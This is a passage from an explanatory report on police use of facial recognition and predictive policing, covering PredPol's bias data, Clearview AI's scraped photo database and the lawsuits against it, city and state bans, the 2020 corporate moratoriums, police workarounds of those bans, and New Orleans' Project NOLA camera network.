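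Good data on PredPol, a widely used product that told police which places to watch, arrived five years later. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) compared PredPol's predictions with the makeup of each neighborhood. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict a crime there. It also predicted more crime in poorer areas than in richer ones. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, told the reporters that nobody else had looked at the data in this way.

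This pattern raises the same problem as the mugshot gallery. If police record more crime where they patrol more, the software will send them back to the same places, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. The deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using PredPol, called this problem "bias-by-proxy." The pattern doesn't prove the predictions were wrong, however, since reported crime may have been higher in those areas.

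### Clearview AI's gallery

Clearview AI gets around the limits of mugshots and driver's licenses by copying, or "scraping," photos from public websites, including social media. It turns each face into a template. Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court opinion, that a customer who submits a photo of someone gets back every other photo of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, relationships, religion and politics.

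The gallery held more than 3 billion images by 2021, so the threshold is especially important. At the hypothetical false match rate used earlier, one in a million comparisons, a search would return about 3,000 pictures of strangers. Reducing that to one picture would require a rate of about one in 3 billion.

Kashmir Hill of the New York Times brought Clearview AI to wide public attention in January 2020 with "The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It," according to Hendrix (2023) in *Your Face Belongs to Us*. No Clearview article with Brandom's byline is known, though he may have edited some of The Verge's coverage. Elizabeth Lopatto is the only Verge writer with a confirmed byline on the company. In *Clearview AI CEO says 'over 2,400 police agencies'*, published in August 2020, she reported on an interview with the chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, who put the price at roughly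 $2,000 a year per officer. She also reported that Miami police had used Clearview to identify a protester they accused of throwing rocks at officers.

The best independent count of Clearview's users came from a list, based on leaked data, that BuzzFeed News published in 2021. It named 1,803 public agencies whose staff had used or tested Clearview before February 2020, running almost 340,000 searches in total. Some of these searches were only demonstrations, or officers looking up themselves and their friends. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Of the agencies listed, 337 confirmed some use, 210 denied it and most of the rest didn't answer.

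The denials aren't reliable, because 69 organizations told BuzzFeed News that they hadn't used Clearview and then discovered that they had. The company had offered free trials to individual officers and encouraged them to "run wild," so police chiefs often didn't know about the searches, and their agencies couldn't audit or disclose them. In Chula Vista, California, a captain insisted that officers couldn't sign up on their own, but later found that several had.

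New Jersey banned its police from using Clearview in January 2020. The leaked data lists more than 7,800 searches by the Bergen County sheriff's office, which denied using the software. Since the data ends in February 2020, most or all of those searches may have come before the ban.

Ton-That said that Clearview was a search engine that finds only public information, and that the First Amendment protected its work. He had a point about the photos, since the people suing Clearview, as Hamilton noted, didn't accuse it of hacking or tricking anyone to get them. But people usually search for someone by name, and Clearview lets them start with a stranger's face. Someone who posts a holiday picture hasn't obviously agreed to be identified that way. Facebook, LinkedIn, Google and Twitter all demanded that Clearview stop scraping their sites.

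### The cases against Clearview

Vermont sued Clearview in March 2020, accusing it of breaking consumer protection and data broker laws and asking a court to make it immediately stop collecting Vermonters' photos (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2020). More than three years later, a judge refused to decide the case without a trial, writing that technology and social norms were both changing too quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Vermont Loses Summary Judgment Bid in Clearview Privacy Case*, 2023). A later ruling dismissed the suit because the state had filed it in the wrong county, according to VTDigger.

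Vermont filed again in April 2025 and lost that December. In *State of Vermont v. Clearview AI, Inc* (2025), Judge Daniel Richardson of the Vermont Superior Court ruled that his court had no jurisdiction because Clearview had no customers in Vermont and hadn't targeted the state. Having Vermonters' faces in its database wasn't enough. BuzzFeed News had found Clearview users in every state except Vermont.

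Richardson accepted that the software was destroying "the ability of an individual to fade into the crowd," but thought this was a problem for lawmakers. Attorney General Charity Clark agreed that the legislature should act. "We aren't the purchaser; we are the purchased," she told VTDigger. She was considering her options at the time, and no appeal is known, so the dismissal appears to stand as of late 2026.

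Other plaintiffs have done somewhat better. In 2022, the ACLU won a settlement under Illinois's biometric privacy law that stops Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with that law. The settlement also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out, an option it has since extended to some other states. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors, so police can still search the database.

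Clearview faced a national class action on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in its database. It couldn't afford a large payment, so it offered the class a deal for the value of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million in early 2024. The people whose faces it had taken would have profited from its growth, and Clearview wouldn't have had to change its business.

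Hamilton's court threw out the approval of that settlement on 13 July 2026 because of how the deal divided the money. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, and nobody had represented that last group separately in the negotiations. The court had no inherent objection to the payment in equity or to the lack of limits on Clearview's conduct, so a new settlement could leave the database unchanged.

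The more serious threat to Clearview may come from Britain, whose data protection regulator fined it and ordered it to delete data. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company is still fighting this and argues that the deletion order could end its business. Clearview also says its software doesn't monitor anyone's behavior, which matters because British law covers foreign companies that monitor people in the UK, even if they have no customers there.

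## What limits did governments and companies set, and have they held?

On 29 August 2018, The Verge published *How should we regulate facial recognition?*, with answers from five people on different sides of the debate. Brandom's byline on the article is unconfirmed, but he became the site's policy editor the next month. Over the following three years, American cities, states and companies tried versions of most of the five answers. Many of the resulting limits were still in force in late 2026, but police in several cities had got around them, usually by having another agency or a private group run the search.

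### The five answers

Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy center at Georgetown Law, wanted companies to get people's permission before using facial recognition on them. Illinois and Texas already required this, so one in eight Americans had that protection. He also wanted rules on bias and accuracy testing, protections for children, and a ban in places like hospitals and schools, even with permission. Requiring permission wouldn't work for crime suspects, because they would refuse. For police, Bedoya's center had drafted a model bill restricting access to driver's license and mugshot databases.

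Brian Brackeen, chief executive of the facial recognition company Kairos, also supported regulation, including consent rules. He wanted the government to set a date for new rules and let the industry work out best practices before then. He thought police needed tighter limits than his banking clients, because police have "both the question and the answer." Unlike a shop with a camera, a city with access to driver's licenses already has photos it can use to identify the people who walk past.

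The philosopher Evan Selinger wanted a complete ban, covering companies as well as governments. He argued that people who use facial recognition every day come to see it as ordinary and will then accept a far bigger surveillance system. He and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog later argued for a national ban in the New York Times. They said that "notice and choice" had failed, which Boing Boing's *Why we should ban facial recognition technology everywhere* (2019) took to mean that people would have to stay indoors to opt out.

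Benji Hutchinson, a vice president at NEC's American arm, opposed a complete moratorium and saw no "burning need for over-legislation." He said the technology had stopped terror attacks, caught criminals and shortened airport lines. He also said NEC spent millions of dollars a year looking for differences in error rates between groups but didn't publish many of the results.

Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts argued that American police had too little oversight for any legal requirement to work. The ACLU wanted a moratorium on government use. Crockford compared facial recognition with wiretaps. To tap a phone, police must get a judge's order and take it to the phone company, which controls the equipment. The company can be liable if it lets them listen without an order, so it has a reason to refuse. With facial recognition, police can hold the photos and run the software themselves,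 and no outsider has to agree to a search or even know about it. A warrant requirement would add a judge's approval, but there would still be no outside company to block a search made without it.

### City bans

San Francisco acted first. The Verge's *San Francisco proposal would ban government facial recognition use in the city* reported that Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a bill in January 2019. The board passed it on 14 May. The ordinance bans city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition or information obtained from it. It doesn't cover businesses or the federally regulated parts of the airport and port. A department that receives a result it didn't ask for doesn't break the law, as long as it logs the result.

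San Francisco's ban took little away from the police at the time, because they had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. Daniel Castro of ITIF, the think tank that later dismissed the complaints about bias, said the ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology." Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate who helped write the ordinance, was more worried that the technology would improve, telling Fortune (2019) that it might "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance." More accurate software would resolve much of Brandom's complaint about bias but increase the risk of the surveillance Hofer feared.

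The city had also forgotten that some of its own devices had built-in facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*. It amended the ordinance that December so that departments could keep such devices if nobody used the feature. Dallas police have made a similar promise about new street cameras, though a police department can change its plans more easily than a city can change an ordinance. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reported that the cameras can recognize faces but that the department doesn't plan to use the function.

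Somerville, Massachusetts, and the California cities of Oakland and Berkeley passed bans later in 2019. More followed in 2020, many after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use of facial recognition, according to a trade group's count that MacMillan (2024) cited in the Washington Post.

Portland, Oregon, came closest to Selinger's position. Its September 2020 ban also covers restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. Amazon lobbied the city for the first time, spending $12,000, and the state's bankers wanted to be able to give police facial recognition evidence in robberies. The council kept businesses in the ban but exempted uses that other laws require, such as Customs checks at the airport.

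### State laws

The consent rules that Bedoya praised in Illinois and Texas apply to companies, so they don't stop a detective from running a search. California did restrict police, but it only banned facial recognition with body cameras, from January 2020 until the start of 2023. Officers could still search with a photo from any other source.

Massachusetts came closer to Crockford's wiretap model. Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign a police reform bill in late 2020 until lawmakers added exceptions to its limits on facial recognition. The version he signed let police request searches through a few state and federal agencies, but usually required a court order. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Baker said such events were the reason to keep the technology available.

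### The company announcements of June 2020

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced limits within four days of one another, during the protests over Floyd's murder. They promised quite different things.

| Company | What it promised | Customers affected | For how long | What could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, 8 June | To stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software | All | No end date | Possibly, more specialized products |
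| Amazon, 10 June | To stop police use of Rekognition | Police | One year, later extended indefinitely | Use by other customers, including groups searching for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Not to sell facial recognition to police | Police, who weren't customers | Until a national law exists | Sales to everyone else |

IBM made its promise in a letter to Congress, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon's four-sentence statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, didn't define "police," which left open whether federal agencies such as ICE could still use the software. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020), a New York privacy group, objected that some law enforcement uses would continue through groups Amazon had exempted. Amazon extended the pause indefinitely on 18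 May 2021, about three weeks before it was due to expire (ACLU, 2021).

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company hadn't been selling facial recognition technology to police and had no plans to until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.

These promises bound only the companies that made them, and none of the three depended on selling facial recognition to police. Amazon, for example, had charged Washington County $6 to $12 a month. Clearview AI relies on government customers and had no reason to make the same promise. Microsoft had warned of this problem in December 2018, describing a "commercial race to the bottom" in which companies had to choose between responsibility and market success. It wanted governments to set minimum standards for every vendor.

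Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. Democrats had already proposed limiting federal use of facial recognition and banning its use with police body cameras, but their bill never became law. No known article by Brandom covers the three announcements.

### How police got around the bans

Some bans allowed police to use the results of facial recognition searches run by others. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found such loopholes in six cities. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology run by other government bodies. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Madison, Wisconsin, a police spokesman said officers could use results from businesses.

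In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought the law allowed the department to accept facial recognition results from businesses and other agencies. Chad Marlow of the ACLU interpreted it as forbidding police to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

San Francisco and Austin had tried to close this gap by banning the use of both facial recognition software and information obtained from it. Their police asked other agencies for searches anyway. MacMillan found that San Francisco officers had made at least five such requests since the ban took effect, none of which produced a match. The department admitted that the requests broke the law but wouldn't say whether it had disciplined anyone, and the city imposed no penalty.

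Austin police received results from at least 13 searches run by police in Leander, a suburb with a Clearview account. In at least six cases, Austin officers had asked for the search in writing. One officer replied to a set of photos, "That's him! Thank you very much." Prosecutors later charged the man in the pictures with aggravated assault. Austin's resolution allows exceptions for imminent danger if the city manager approves, but the police department said that neither it nor the city had authorized these searches.

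Whether police broke the law is less clear when they didn't ask for a search directly. In 2020, San Francisco police sent a bulletin with a picture of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun. A regional intelligence center, which the city's ban doesn't cover, ran the picture through facial recognition software and sent back a name. The police said several officers had already recognized him. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan that police commonly sent such bulletins knowing that other agencies might run a search. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." San Francisco's ordinance excuses only results that a department didn't request or solicit, so a court would have to decide whether sending a bulletin to get help counts as soliciting a result.

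Outsiders rarely find out about these searches. Investigators seldom mention them in police reports. Because police treat a match as a lead, prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it, and defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about.

San Francisco's ban now depends heavily on private lawsuits. Secure Justice, a watchdog group that Hofer runs, sued the city in July 2024, arguing that violations went well beyond the six that police had admitted by then, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. The case was still going in 2026, when Hofer discussed it in 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*

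Residents who win such cases can recover their legal fees from the city. In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to end this, arguing that the fees encourage baseless suits and that Hofer was profiting from a law he had written. The city has beaten at least one suit under the ordinance, over police use of private cameras during the 2020 protests, according to The Voice of San Francisco. But the EFF considers the fees important for holding the city to the law, and without them few residents could afford to sue. Dorsey's bill was still pending when Bultman's *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF* described another proposal to weaken the ordinance in 2026.

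Voters had already loosened the rules in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the board. The ban on facial recognition is still in the city's code, and the police accept that it applies to them, so 48 Hills goes too far in calling it ineffectual now. However, Proposition E exempted police cameras and drones from the chapter that contains the ban, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban still applies to those devices.

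### New Orleans

New Orleans relaxed its ban on facial recognition in 2022, but its police still broke the new rules. Before the change, officials had assured the public for years that the city didn't use facial recognition, but the ACLU of Louisiana (2020) obtained nearly 50 pages of emails, going back to 2018, in which city police asked the state police to run searches. According to EPIC's *Project Dystopia*, the council's new rules allowed searches in specific violent crime cases but still prohibited facial recognition as a "surveillance tool."

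That same year, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA added live facial recognition to its network of street cameras. Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded the nonprofit in 2009. By December 2025 it had over 5,000 cameras, hosted by residents and businesses that pay a fee, according to WBHM's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* About 200 of them compared passing faces with a "hot list" of about 250 people. When the software reported a match, it alerted Lagarde's staff, and for about two years an app also alerted police officers on their phones. Staff could also search up to 30 days of recordings for a face and trace where that person had been.

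A list of 250 is a tiny gallery, but the cameras see a great many faces. Under the hypothetical false match rate used earlier, one in a million comparisons, the expected number of false matches per passer-by is:

250 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00025

That is one false alert for every 4,000 people. If 100,000 people passed the cameras in a day, the system would produce about 25 false alerts. Lagarde says there are hundreds of alerts on busy days, but that figure doesn't show how many are correct.

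Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts to her officers in April 2025, shortly before the Washington Post revealed the program. By then the system had played a role in dozens of arrests, and nobody had told the people arrested about it. The council considered a measure to permit live use but put off its decision that September, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). By December the measure had stalled. Project NOLA was still running searches for state and federal agencies, and Lagarde was sending city police what he called "unsolicited" tips.

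City officers kept asking for searches despite the pause. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, described emails that the privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. As late as November 2025, officers were sending Lagarde photos of suspects to find. In one email that month, Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account." Another officer wanted footage from before a robbery that showed a suspect wearing a particular bag.

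Stanley, the ACLU analyst Brandom had interviewed about license plates, concluded that the practice was probably continuing. He acknowledged that he had no proof, because Wollenweber had received no records from after November. The police dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that sending photos to Project NOLA didn't count as using facial recognition. In August 2026, Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reported that the group's website still offered automatic alarms for any "known shoplifter or blacklisted person."

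Police get access to the cameras through Project NOLA, much as they get wiretaps through a phone company. But a phone company can be liable if it allows a tap without a court order, while Lagarde asks officers only for a case number, a rule he set himself. He also decides who goes on the hot list. Wollenweber says that staff have added people because they appeared on social media with a suspected gang member.

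Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a public one because the cameras' owners can unplug them. That gives bar owners a say, but not the people walking past. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, said the private arrangement removes the guardrails that normally apply to police and prosecutors, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

Kirkpatrick also doubts that a private business can protect privacy, and she wants the city to have its own live system. The obstacle is immigration enforcement. The city says it wouldn't lend the tool to ICE, but a Louisiana law requires local officials to assist the agency, as French (2025) reported. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told WBHM that no city ordinance could stop the state or federal government from taking over such a system.

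### What police gain

The case for police use is strongest when a police department is short of staff and a dangerous person is at large. Kirkpatrick and her supporters call live facial recognition a "force-multiplier." They say Project NOLA helped find two escaped prisoners within minutes and helped respond to the New Year's Day attack in the French Quarter, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. Tim Blake, who owns a bar there and hosts two of the cameras, says he and his staff feel safer.

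These examples make it plausible that facial recognition sometimes helps, as it did after the Capital Gazette shooting. They don't show how often it helps or how it affects overall crime. Supporters credit Project NOLA with a pronounced drop in crime in New Orleans, but property and violent crime have also fallen significantly in San Francisco, where police are barred from using facial recognition. A convincing study would have to compare similar places with and without the technology, and separate its effect from those of other cameras, extra officers and wider trends.

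Police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on a busy street in 2001. Logs obtained by the ACLU showed that the system made many errors and didn't identify a single person in the police database. Software has improved so much since then that Tampa's results are little help in judging a modern system. But because the police kept logs, outsiders could count the failures as well as the successes. The stalled New Orleans measure would have required the police to report to the council every quarter.
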